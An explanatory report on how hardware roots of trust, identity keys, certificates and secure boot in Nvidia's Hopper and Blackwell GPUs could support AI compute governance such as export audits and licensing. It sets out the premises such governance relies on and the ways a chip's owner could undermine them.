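# Hardware roots of trust and secure boot in AI accelerators as a basis for governance

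## What a root of trust is and why regulators want to use one

A root of trust is the part of a chip that everyone has to assume works correctly, because every later security check on the chip depends on it. In the accelerators that train and run large AI models (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, from Nvidia), it consists of a small amount of read-only code, some keys stored in the silicon, and a security processor that uses them. These parts let a GPU identify itself as a particular chip, block firmware that the chip's maker did not approve, and produce a signed report of the firmware it started.

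Chip makers added these features for paying customers. A bank that rents a GPU in someone else's data center, for example, wants evidence that the machine is secure before it uploads anything. Since early 2024, researchers and think tanks have proposed that governments rely on the same features for export audits, chip licensing and even treaty verification. But features that reassure a willing customer may not withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip and wants to defeat them.

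### Firmware, hashes, signatures and certificates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. On a GPU, firmware means the manufacturer's programs for the chip's internal controllers, which run below the driver and anything the user installs.

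A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 or 384 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing two 48-byte hashes is therefore enough to check whether a firmware image of several megabytes is the expected one.

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign an image *m*, the maker computes its hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Anyone can then use the public key to check whether *s* is valid for H(*m*). If it is, someone holding the private key signed exactly this image, though the image may still contain bugs or be out of date.

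All this requires knowing whose public key it is. A certificate is a short document that contains a public key and a statement about its holder, such as "this key belongs to GPU number such-and-such". It is signed by someone whose key the reader already accepts. Certificates can form a chain, in which a maker's top-level key signs a certificate for a lower key, and the lower key signs one for a single chip. The chain has to end at a key that the reader accepts without further proof.

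The same regress occurs inside the chip. The driver depends on the firmware, and an earlier piece of firmware can check a later one, but nothing checks what runs first. On a GPU, this starting point is the boot ROM, code that the maker fixes in the silicon during manufacture, together with the public key (or the hash of one) that the code uses for its first check. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026), a survey of hardware security, describes such a root as the first link in a chain of trust, in place before any untrusted code executes. Engineers describe this trust as transitive. If the boot ROM is sound and checks the next stage before handing over control, that stage is sound too, and so on up the chain, but a flaw in the boot ROM can undermine every later stage.

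### An altered firmware image, handled three ways

Secure boot, measured boot and attestation are easy to confuse, and much policy writing confuses them.

Suppose a data center operator wants a GPU to under-report how much work it does. The operator takes the manufacturer's firmware image, changes the few instructions that count the work, writes the modified image to the memory the GPU boots from, and turns the machine off and on again.

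With secure boot, the boot ROM reads the firmware image, computes its hash and checks the maker's signature against it. The operator cannot sign an altered image with the maker's key, so the check fails and the altered firmware never runs. The GPU then either does not start or falls back to an intact copy, and nobody outside the building learns what happened.

With measured boot alone, the altered firmware still runs, but the previous boot stage first computes the firmware's hash and stores it where later code cannot overwrite it. The earlier stage has to take this measurement because, if the altered firmware measured itself, the operator would have it record the original's hash. The GPU then holds an accurate record of a change it did nothing to prevent, and that record is still inside a machine the operator controls.

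Attestation sends the record to a verifier, whoever checks the report and decides whether to rely on it. The verifier first sends the GPU a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old report. The GPU signs that number and its stored hashes with a private key that stays inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the device creates its key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the verifier receives the public key before any measurement takes place. The verifier checks the signature and compares the firmware hash with the maker's list of released firmware. Because the altered firmware's hash is not on the list, the verifier knows that this GPU is running something else. The verifier may then withhold its data or question the operator, but the attestation has not stopped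 the altered firmware from running.

Secure boot and measured boot also go by other names. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain*, a guide for firmware developers, uses the common but unhelpful synonyms "verified boot" for secure boot and "trusted boot" for measured boot.

In practice, designers want the three together. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for facilities that hold valuable AI models, envisages accelerators that collect measurements during secure boot and sign them with hardware-protected keys, so that a remote party can check them without trusting the host computer. One reason to combine them is that secure boot on its own accepts any image with a valid signature, including an old release with a known vulnerability, and the measurement shows which release was loaded.

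### Maker, owner, tenant, regulator

Four parties have an interest in the chip, and they want different things from it.

The maker designs the chip, signs its firmware and certifies its identity. It wants to stop others from altering that firmware, and it has commercial reasons for controlling what a chip can do after it is sold. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and wired them together for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. They also suggest that a maker might accept government monitoring if it meant fewer export restrictions and so more customers.

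The owner, who possesses and operates the chip, may be a cloud company, an AI laboratory, a ministry or a smuggler's end customer. Honest owners have used roots of trust for years. Google, for example, verifies remotely that attackers have not compromised the chips in its data centers, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An honest owner might also welcome a cheap way to show that its GPUs are still where it said they would be. But O'Gara and colleagues take seriously owners' fear that a reporting mechanism would leak trade secrets or widen state surveillance, and they recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency developed with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to voice messages, and which never came into wide use. Some owners will also want to break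 the rules, so in governance uses the owner is the possible adversary.

A tenant runs work on a chip that someone else owns and wants to keep the owner from accessing its code and data. Nvidia offers a confidential mode, a GPU setting that protects the tenant's work from the host machine and its administrators. The tenant can check this protection through attestation. In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a data provider uses attestation to confirm that an accelerator is genuine and running authorized firmware before sending it anything sensitive.

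Regulators, here including export-control offices, treaty bodies and their auditors, want to know where chips are and what people use them for, and sometimes want to stop that use. At present they mostly have to rely on what others tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examines the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for training a model, the reporting rules in a US executive order revoked in January 2025, and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and finds that all three rely on developers' own figures with no independent technical check. Export controls have a similar problem after a chip is sold. US export policy has also loosened. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) records that on 13 January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security formalized a decision to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable accelerators to China. Regulators face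 much the same uncertainty about the later use of a chip exported lawfully under conditions as they do about a smuggled one. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service and the US Chip Security Act both concern tracking chips after sale.

In ordinary commerce, the tenant checks the hardware or hires someone to do it. The governance proposals would have the regulator do this instead. The idea is attractive because tenants and regulators need to check much the same things about the same hardware, and neither wants to depend on the owner's word. But a cloud company gains from passing the check honestly because it wants the tenant's business, while an owner who is evading a rule gains by cheating.

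### What has been proposed on this foundation

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed two kinds of "on-chip governance mechanisms", verification and operating licences. Verification lets a chip's user make claims that another party can check, such as how much computation a training run took. An operating licence is a key that the maker or a regulator renews periodically, and the chip stops working without it. The report described a hardened security module that would block a data-center AI chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and any licence it needed was current. CNAS judged that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had much of the necessary hardware, but commercial versions were not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It therefore suggested starting with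 firmware updates, then moving to chips on which tampering leaves lasting evidence, and finally to chips that resist tampering. It estimated that the technical work would take leading firms between 18 months and four years.

The other publication, the RAND Corporation's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), looked for technical features that could exempt chips from export-control categories, and examined the attacks those features would have to survive. It discussed two mechanisms, which Ansari summarizes. Under "Offline Licensing", a GPU drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. Under "Fixed Set", a GPU exchanges data at full speed only with a preauthorized group of other chips, so that a buyer cannot combine small lots into a large training cluster. RAND started from Nvidia's H100, which already had keys fused in at manufacture,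 secure boot and attestation. A few months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) claimed that a firmware update could add a minimal form of offline licensing within a year to existing chips with some fairly common security features.

The most ambitious line of work is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a design in which each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world and can see all the data and instructions that pass. If someone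 broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the private key with which the device signs its claims. The processor could merely verify claims, or it could enforce rules, and the power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The owner might have to install firmware updates every three months or so, with the chip blocked until they did.

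Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they say that early versions may have to compromise on security and that a very high standard of physical protection could take several years. The second part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for a design that is deployable by 2027. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to make do with the confidential-computing features that GPUs already have, so even this proposal would initially depend on today's roots of trust.

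### The argument in five premises

Reduced to its steps, the case for letting a regulator depend on these features runs like this:

1. Each chip has an identity that nobody can copy.
2. The chip runs only firmware that its maker has signed.
3. The chip reports truthfully which firmware it loaded.
4. Premises 1 to 3 hold against the owner, who has the chip in hand and may want to break them.
5. The firmware that the chip loaded determines what the chip goes on to compute.

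Therefore a regulator can rely on the chip, either for evidence about its use or to enforce a rule.

Not every use needs all five premises. An auditor who only wants to know whether a given GPU still exists and responds needs premise 1, which must hold even if the owner tries to defeat it. Offline licensing involves no report, because the check takes place on the chip. It depends on premise 2, since an owner who can load firmware without the licence check doesn't need a licence. If each licence is for one chip only, it also depends on premise 1. A treaty under which states show that they trained no model above some limit needs all five premises, plus some way of accounting for chips outside the scheme.

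Premise 5 is about a different layer of software. A GPU's firmware comes from its maker and may be identical for thousands of customers, while the training run is a program that one customer loads later. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) similarly points out that a system can attest to a particular model version only if someone has set it up to measure the model file as well as the boot configuration, and not all deployments do this.

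The argument also depends on the maker being honest. The maker signs the firmware and vouches for the identity of every chip, and the same paper observes that attestation shifts the need for trust to the hardware vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence but does not remove it. An American export office may accept Nvidia's word, but a Chinese treaty negotiator presumably would not, which is why Petrie and colleagues want an open-source design and a supply chain that all parties can monitor.

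## How a chip gets a secret identity key

The argument's first premise is that each chip has an identity nobody can copy. This requires a private key that exists only inside the chip, so that no other chip can correctly sign a verifier's random number. A serial number isn't enough, because anyone who has read it can repeat it.

Nvidia uses elliptic-curve keys. The private key is a whole number *d*, up to 384 bits long, and the public key is a point on a curve, *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point that everybody uses. A chip can calculate *Q* from *d* in well under a second, but calculating *d* from *Q* would take a conventional computer about 2^192 steps by the best known methods. Anyone who wants to copy a GPU's identity would therefore have to get *d* some other way, so the key's security depends heavily on how *d* got into the chip and who had access to it at the time.

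### Injecting a key at the factory

Chips usually keep a fixed secret in eFuses, one-time-programmable bits on the die. Each eFuse is a narrow conducting link, and a strong pulse of current permanently raises its resistance. An intact link typically reads as 0 and a blown one as 1, so a 384-bit key takes 384 fuses plus some extra for error checking. At every power-on, a circuit copies the pattern into registers that only the security processor should be able to read. Someone who got back into the programming circuit could blow more fuses but could not turn any 1 back into a 0, so the change would almost certainly ruin the key.

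With factory injection, the key begins outside the chip. A typical sequence runs like this:

1. A hardware security module (a hardened computer that stores and handles keys) generates the key pair.
2. The module encrypts the private key and sends it to the test machine on the production line.
3. The test machine decrypts the key and feeds it into the chip through the test contacts.
4. The chip blows its fuses to match and checks the result.
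5. The test machine blows one more fuse, which closes this route for good.
6. The maker issues a certificate for the public key and erases the private key everywhere outside the chip.

Until the last step, the private key exists in at least two places besides the chip. Administrators of the security module or the test machine might be able to see it, as might anyone who had tapped the test contacts. If one of them saves a copy, a laptop holding it can answer identity challenges exactly as the GPU would, and examining the GPU would not reveal that the key had been copied. One test machine handles thousands of chips, so a single dishonest employee could copy thousands of keys. The maker can reduce this risk by encrypting each key so that only the chip can decrypt it, but then the chip must already hold a secret for decryption, and that secret may be the same in every chip of the model.

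The fuse pattern remains in the silicon even when the power is off, so an attacker with a laboratory can open the package and take as long as necessary to look for it. Designers can make the pattern less useful by storing the secret in encrypted form and building the decryption key into the chip's logic. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, supports this approach.

### Generating the secret on the die

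A chip can also make its own key using a built-in random number generator, a circuit that turns electrical noise into bits. On the production line, the chip draws *d* from this generator, records it by blowing its own fuses, calculates *Q*, and outputs only *Q*. The test machine sends *Q* to the maker's certificate authority, the system that signs certificates.

If the design works as described, nobody outside the chip ever sees *d*, and there are no copies to destroy. Anyone relying on the key must instead trust the people who designed the circuit. An engineer could weaken the generator so that it produced only a few billion different values, then try them all until one matched a given *Q*. A test mode that could still read the fuses would also expose *d*.

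The factory worker now has no key to steal, but can try to get a certificate for a GPU that doesn't exist. The worker generates a key pair on a laptop and submits the public key as though it came from a new GPU. If the certificate authority signs it, the worker can impersonate a genuine GPU. Factory injection has the same weakness. The maker can guard against this with record checks, such as reconciling the number of certificates with the number of good dies from each wafer. It can also require the chip to authenticate its request with a secret that factory staff don't have.

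On-die generation does nothing about later physical attack. The fuses hold the same sort of pattern, and it is just as permanent.

### Rebuilding the secret from a PUF

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation, so the chip doesn't have to store the secret. The usual example is a block of ordinary on-chip memory. Each memory cell has two halves that are designed to be identical but never quite are. When the power comes on, the cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on which half is slightly stronger. Thousands of cells produce a pattern that differs from chip to chip but is mostly the same each time a given chip powers on.

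Some cells are nearly balanced and flip with temperature, voltage or age. A cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip keeps *helper data*, extra bits that let it correct the errors.

Here is a toy version for one key bit and five cells. At the factory the cells come up as 10110. The chip picks a random key bit, say 1, and writes it out five times as 11111. It then compares the two strings and records a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. The result, 01001, is the helper data, which the chip can keep in ordinary memory. Months later one cell flips and the pattern comes up as 10010. The chip compares this with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011. Most of the digits are 1, so the key bit is 1.

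Real designs need stronger codes than this. If every cell has a 10% chance of flipping, the majority of five is wrong about 0.9% of the time. At that rate, 256 bits would all be correct at only about one power-on in nine.

The helper data should be safe to publish, but only if the cells are equally likely to come up as 0 or 1. In that case, somebody who reads 01001 knows that the cells originally came up as either 10110 or 01001, but can't tell which, so the key bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if 70% of the cells on this type of chip come up as 1, 10110 is more likely than 01001 because it has more 1s, and a guess that the key bit is 1 will be right 70% of the time.

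As with on-die generation, the secret never has to leave the chip, but a dishonest worker could still submit a laptop's public key for certification. The chip also takes its first reading of the cells during manufacture. If the test equipment can see that raw pattern, a worker who saves it along with the helper data can calculate the key at any later time. An attacker who later opens a powered-down chip finds helper data but no stored key, so they must attack the cells themselves or a running chip, which is harder than imaging fuses. However, an owner who manages to erase the helper data can make the chip lose its identity.

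### What Nvidia says about its own keys

Nvidia describes its GPU keys as fused, which suggests that they don't come from a PUF but doesn't settle whether they come from outside the chip. According to the most detailed source, Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia burns a unique ECC-384 identity key (the elliptic-curve type described above) into each H100's fuses. Nvidia keeps the public half and destroys all copies of the private half during manufacture. A customer can get the matching certificate from the GPU or from Nvidia's Device Identity Service, using a "Per Device Identifier" embedded in every chip.

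The mention of destroying copies suggests that private keys existed outside the fuses for a while, which would fit factory injection. But one word is weak evidence, and Nertney doesn't say where Nvidia generates the keys.

The updated version of the paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), still mentions the fused key but no longer mentions destroying copies of it. The update drops the whole chapter on attesting the GPU, which had contained the promise to destroy copies, so this looks more like editing than a change in practice. For Blackwell, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture and that software, firmware and the host system never see. This describes only the finished chip, so the key could have been either injected at the factory or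 generated on the die. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a summary by the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems, Intel and AMD processors use broadly the same scheme, with a key for each chip and a certificate from the manufacturer.

An outsider with an H100 and the right software can confirm that the GPU has a certificate that leads back to Nvidia and contains a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. They can also confirm that the GPU can produce signatures that only this key, or another key certified by it, could have made. Someone with access to many GPUs can check that no two of their certificates contain the same public key.

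The claims that matter most against a cheat are harder to verify. Nobody outside Nvidia can confirm that the key is in fuses without taking chips apart. Researchers can look for ways software might read the key, and finding none would give some reassurance but wouldn't prove that none exist. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied the H100's confidential mode by intercepting traffic between the GPU and its driver, and filled the gaps from Nvidia's patents. They conclude that only one internal security processor, called SEC2, can access the identity key. But they also found that an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents assign attestation to different processors, and they couldn't determine which was right because the code that runs inside the GPU is closed.

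No one can tell from a chip whether other copies of its private key have been destroyed. A GPU behaves the same whether Nvidia has erased every other copy or kept one. The public keys don't help either, because a maker could calculate every private key *d* from a single master secret and the chip's serial number, and the resulting public keys would look random to anyone without the master secret. There is no sign that Nvidia does this, but a government that distrusts Nvidia could not rule it out by testing chips, however many it bought. It would have to send people to watch the provisioning, and they could vouch only for the machines they had seen.

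### Issuing and revoking certificates

A key identifies a chip once the maker signs a certificate for it. The signature has to come from the maker because an impostor could sign a certificate for itself, so Nertney's description of the GPU's certificate as "signed with" its own unique key must be loose wording. Gu and colleagues extracted a chain of five certificates from an H100. Nvidia's root certificate is at the top, followed by one for the GPU model, one for a "Provisioner" authority, and the identity certificate that the Provisioner signs for the individual chip. The identity key signs the fifth certificate, which is for an attestation key that the GPU derives from its fused secret and firmware measurements and uses to sign its reports. The top three certificates come from the driver, which the owner might have altered, so the verifier replaces the supplied root with its own copy.

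For its switch trays (networking equipment, not GPUs), Nvidia describes a root certificate authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and below them a separate authority for each manufacturing facility, which directly signs the certificates of devices made there. The "Provisioner" in the GPU chain may well play the same role as a facility's authority, though Nvidia's description of the trays doesn't establish that. If the Provisioner does play that role, the signing key in each factory is a more valuable target than any single chip's key, because whoever can use it can produce identities for any number of GPUs that don't exist. Nvidia could revoke the facility's certificate, but this would also invalidate the identity of every genuine GPU the facility had certified.

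Organizations other than the maker can also issue certificates. Industrial standards distinguish two kinds of device identifier. OPC Foundation's *Device Identity* describes the first, the initial device identifier, as proof of a device's origin. Another organization, such as a distributor, can sign the second, a locally significant identifier. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that customers can load their own certificate chains into spare slots on the ConnectX-9, a network card. A regulator could do something similar with GPUs. An inspector would challenge a GPU on site and sign a statement that a chip with that public key was in that building on that date. The regulator could keep the statement in its own database, so the GPU wouldn't need a spare slot.

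The maker can revoke a certificate to withdraw it. To check for this, the verifier sends the certificate's identifier to Nvidia's status service, which returns the certificate's current status. Gu and colleagues observed the verifier doing this for each certificate in the chain. Revocation can apparently be temporary too. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a warning for certificates revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD", which in the general certificate standard means a suspension that the issuer can lift. That might suit a GPU that has been reported stolen but could still be recovered.

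Nvidia's *API Documentation* gives a sample query that skips verification of the reply's signature and omits the random number that would show the reply is fresh. These settings are fine for trying out the service, but a regulator who copied them into an audit tool could accept a forged or outdated reply.

Verifiers can run most of the other checks themselves, but they depend on Nvidia for revocation data. Even the local verifier for Nvidia GPUs in Intel's attestation service gets this data from Nvidia. Nertney allows for sites with no outside connection, though these rely on revocation data that may be stale.

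Revocation also doesn't stop a GPU from computing, because it only changes an entry in Nvidia's records. When a GPU's certificate chain fails the revocation check, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. A bank renting a GPU would presumably do so, but a smuggler's customer can ignore the advice. Revocation can also affect a legitimate user. If someone has copied a GPU's key, the GPU and the copy have the same certificate, so Nvidia can't revoke one without revoking the other.

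A missing or unfamiliar key isn't always suspicious. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes data-center hardware designs, distinguishes revocation from what it calls deactivation. Some devices derive their identity key from other inputs, and when one of those inputs changes, the device gets a new key pair that doesn't match the old certificate. An H100's identity key should not change this way if Nvidia burns it directly into fuses, but a regulator who wanted to cover several makers' chips would have to allow for such changes.

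### Ten thousand serial numbers, 9,400 responses

Suppose a regulator has a list of 10,000 GPUs sold to one company. Nvidia matches each serial number to a certificate. The regulator sends the company a different random number for each GPU and gives it a week to return each GPU's signature. By the end of the week, the company has returned 9,400 valid signatures, and none of the certificates has been revoked.

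The regulator now knows that somebody used 9,400 particular private keys that week. If premise 1 holds, 9,400 of the listed GPUs still exist and work well enough to sign. This is better than counting boxes in a warehouse, because an owner can move the same boxes between visits and have them counted twice. One GPU cannot sign for another, and if two companies claim the same GPU, a shared register will show the duplicate.

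All of this depends on the private keys staying in the chips. If a factory worker had saved 500 of them and sold them to the company, the company could export those 500 GPUs illegally, sign for them using a laptop, and still return 9,400 valid signatures. Only 8,900 of those signatures would come from GPUs, and the regulator could not tell from the signatures which 500 were false. Extracting keys from finished chips would have the same effect. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential mode does not defend against "sophisticated physical attacks".

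Even if every key is secure, the signatures don't show where a GPU is. A GPU produces an equally valid signature in Virginia or Shenzhen, and the company can forward the random number to it over the internet and get the reply back in a second. The signatures don't show who owns the GPU either. The company might have sold 2,000 of the GPUs on condition that the buyer keeps answering the regulator's challenges. Nvidia's certificate ties a key to a chip, and the buyer's name is only in the sales records.

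The test can support a lower limit on how many of the listed GPUs survive, but it puts no upper limit on the company's computing power. Besides the 9,400, the company could own another 5,000 GPUs that it bought second-hand or had smuggled in. The regulator never sent those a challenge because they weren't on the list.

That leaves the 600 GPUs that did not respond. Some will have failed, and others may be in a storeroom, in a server that was down that week, or at Nvidia for repair. If 2% of GPUs fail permanently each year and these are two years old, about 400 should have failed by now, which leaves 200 to explain. The company can make the same estimate and pass off GPUs it has sold illegally as ordinary failures. So the regulator should ask to see the dead boards, and check any that the company says it returned against Nvidia's repair records. But a GPU that no longer works generally cannot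 sign anything, so for these 600, which matter most, the inspector may have to rely on the serial numbers on labels, which are easy to copy.

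## Secure boot in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

A GPU's identity key can show which chip is responding, but not what that chip is running. Premise 2, that the chip runs only firmware its maker has signed, is supposed to cover this. Nvidia makes this claim for its two recent generations of data-center GPU, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell. According to Nertney, Nvidia writes and signs all the firmware that runs on an H100, and the GPU verifies it before running it. Nertney and Mandakolathur extend the claim to Blackwell and say that hardware prevents anyone from changing the firmware between loading and the next reset. Without that protection, an owner could load genuine firmware, then alter it in memory after it passed the check.

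### How Nvidia's firmware checks developed

Nertney's account of the earlier generations starts with the V100, which used "AES authentication" to detect corrupted or altered firmware. AES is a symmetric cipher, so checking a message requires the same secret key as creating it. A chip that checks firmware this way must therefore contain a key that could also authenticate forged firmware, and an owner might be able to extract it. Public-key signatures avoid this risk because the chip needs only the maker's public key, which can't be used to sign firmware. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) lists public-key authentication among Hopper's security features but doesn't say whether earlier GPUs had it.

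On the T4, Nvidia encrypted the firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for vulnerabilities. Because of this encryption, a regulator's own experts would need Nvidia's help to find out what the firmware does.

Ampere systems added an external root of trust, a microcontroller outside the GPU that checks whether Nvidia has revoked the firmware. Hopper then introduced the confidential mode. Nvidia's blog post *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* divides the history slightly differently, grouping encryption and revocation under Turing (the T4's generation) and Ampere together and listing the on-die root of trust as new in Hopper. It also mentions countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or clock at a precise moment to make it skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. Both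 accounts are only a few sentences long and report no tests, so they show what Nvidia was trying to prevent but not how well it succeeded.

### From power-on to a working GPU

Three small processors on the GPU are relevant to secure boot, all separate from the cores that do the AI arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the on-die root of trust. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU while it runs. SEC2 is a security processor whose role is less clear. Some boards also have the external root of trust, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736 controller.

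The fullest public description of the boot sequence is the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Nvidia engineer Zhi Wang wrote it in 2026 for developers of Nova, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs. Gu and colleagues fill in some details from Nvidia's own driver, and an answer on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, covers the external chip. Together they give this sequence:

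1. If the board has an external root of trust, it starts first, reads the FSP's firmware from the board's flash memory and checks it.
2. The FSP starts from its boot ROM, which checks the same firmware again and runs it. None of this involves the host computer's CPU.
3. The driver, which runs on the host, waits for a status register to show that the FSP is ready. It puts two more firmware images in the host's memory and sends the FSP a "chain of trust" message.
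4. The FSP copies the first of these images, the first mutable code, and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts the code.
5. The first mutable code reserves some GPU memory, copies the second image into it and checks that image too. This is the resource manager, which then starts on the GSP and takes over the running of the GPU.

In step 4, the FSP has to fetch the image before checking it because the owner controls the memory that holds the original. If the FSP checked the image there first, the owner could swap in a different one before the FSP fetched it.

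The name "First Mutable Code" (FMC) is a little misleading, since the FSP's own firmware is also replaceable and runs earlier. Gu and colleagues use this name, while Wang expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller" (Falcon is an older family of Nvidia controllers), but both refer to the same component.

The sources also differ over which chip is the real root. Wang calls the FSP the GPU's internal root of trust, whereas the forum answer treats the external chip as more fundamental because it starts first and controls updates to the flash memory. A regulator should care more about the FSP because an owner can't separate it from the GPU. The external chip is a separate component on the circuit board, and not every board has one. If an owner replaced the external chip, the FSP's boot ROM should still reject altered firmware.

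### What the driver sends

The chain-of-trust message contains the address of the first mutable code, a SHA-384 hash of that code, an RSA-3K public key and a signature. It also specifies where the FSP should reserve a region of GPU memory and where it can find a set of boot arguments. The format has two versions. In a draft of the Nova code (Hubbard, 2026, *Hopper/Blackwell: add FSP Chain of Trust boot*), Hopper uses version 1 and Blackwell uses version 2.

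RSA is an older signature method than the elliptic-curve method Nvidia uses for identity keys. The public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*, and "3K" means that *n* is 3,072 bits long. To check a signature *s*, the FSP calculates *s*^*e* mod *n*, the remainder when *s*^*e* is divided by *n*. The result should equal the image's hash, padded in a standard way to the length of *n*. Nobody knows a practical way to find a valid *s* for a new hash without the private key.

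Wang writes that both generations use an RSA-3K signature, but this may be wrong. An RSA signature is as long as the key's modulus, so an RSA-3K signature is always 3,072 bits, or 384 bytes. Hubbard (2025), however, replying to a reviewer of an earlier draft, wrote that the signature size differs between Hopper and Blackwell. One of the two generations presumably uses a different signature method or key length.

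The signature covers the image but not the rest of the message. An owner who modifies the driver can send any memory locations and boot arguments, and Nvidia's signed code has to handle them safely. Blackwell seems to rely on the driver for slightly less of this information. According to a comment in Hubbard's code, Blackwell's FSP expects the fields for the location and size of one protected memory region to be zero, and gets that information elsewhere.

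### How the FSP could know that the key is Nvidia's

The public key in the message comes from a file on the owner's disk. According to Wang, the FSP "verifies the signature against the provided public key and hash". If the FSP checked nothing else, an owner could get altered firmware accepted by generating a new RSA key pair, signing the altered image and sending the FSP the new public key.

A chip normally prevents this by storing a hash of the maker's public key in its boot ROM or fuses. A hash takes up much less space than the key itself and identifies it just as well. The full check then has three parts:

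- The hash of the supplied public key matches the one in the chip. Otherwise the owner could use their own key.
- The hash of the image matches the hash in the message. Otherwise the owner could send Nvidia's genuine key, hash and signature along with an altered image.
- The signature is valid for that hash and that key.

Ordinary computers solve the same problem in a similar way. According to Nertney, a motherboard stores certificates in advance, often for the main operating-system vendors, and uses them to check any software the computer tries to start.

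Wang's document doesn't explain how the FSP recognizes Nvidia's key, probably because the driver only passes the key along and its developers don't need to know. Nvidia's claim that the GPU accepts only Nvidia-signed firmware implies that the check exists, but the public sources don't show where the chip stores its copy of the key or hash, or how many keys it accepts.

An outsider could test part of this with an H100 and a modified driver. They could change one bit of the first mutable code and confirm that the FSP rejects it, then sign the altered image with their own key and try again. If the FSP accepted it, premise 2 would be false. A rejection would be good evidence that the FSP doesn't accept just any key, but it would not rule out a second key that somebody else holds. A government that suspected Nvidia of hiding one would need to inspect the boot ROM and any fuses that store keys.

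Premise 2 has one advantage over premise 1. The identity key's private half is inside the chip, so an owner with a good enough laboratory might extract it. The private key that signs firmware never needs to leave Nvidia, so an owner could not get it by taking a GPU apart and would have to get around the signature check some other way, as people have done on earlier Nvidia chips.

### Ampere's longer chain

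Ampere has no FSP. Its boot chain starts in SEC2 and uses different privilege levels. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, "heavy-secured" code can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies its signature. "Light-secured" code has fewer privileges. According to comments in the Linux kernel's *falcon.rs*, a controller can enter light-secured mode only from heavy-secured mode, after heavy-secured code has checked the light-secured code's signature. Unsigned code can also run, but without privileges.

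On an A100, the boot ROM in SEC2 checks a heavy-secured program called Booter, which then checks the resource manager. The resource manager runs as light-secured code on the GSP. Before Booter starts, another heavy-secured program, FWSEC, runs on the GSP. Wang left FWSEC out of his diagram but explained where it belongs when Courbot (2026) asked about it in a review.

| | Ampere | Hopper and Blackwell |
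|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Boot ROM in SEC2 | Boot ROM in the FSP |
| Intermediate code | FWSEC on the GSP, then Booter on SEC2 | First mutable code |
| Final stage | Resource manager on the GSP | Resource manager on the GSP |
| Driver's job | Extract firmware, manage two processors and run the stages in order | Send one message and wait for the reply |

Both designs are meant to ensure that the GSP runs only a resource manager with a valid signature. But on Ampere, the driver directs the boot process, and the owner controls the driver. An owner can stop between stages, repeat one or run them in the wrong order to see whether the GPU handles this incorrectly. The newer design gives owners fewer opportunities to do this, which should make such errors less likely, but it doesn't make the signature any harder to forge.

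Nvidia's Ada GPUs are roughly as old as Hopper but don't use the FSP, as a developer pointed out in an exchange with Tabi (2026) about the Nova code. A regulator therefore can't assume that every Nvidia GPU released since Hopper uses it.

### Disagreements about SEC2

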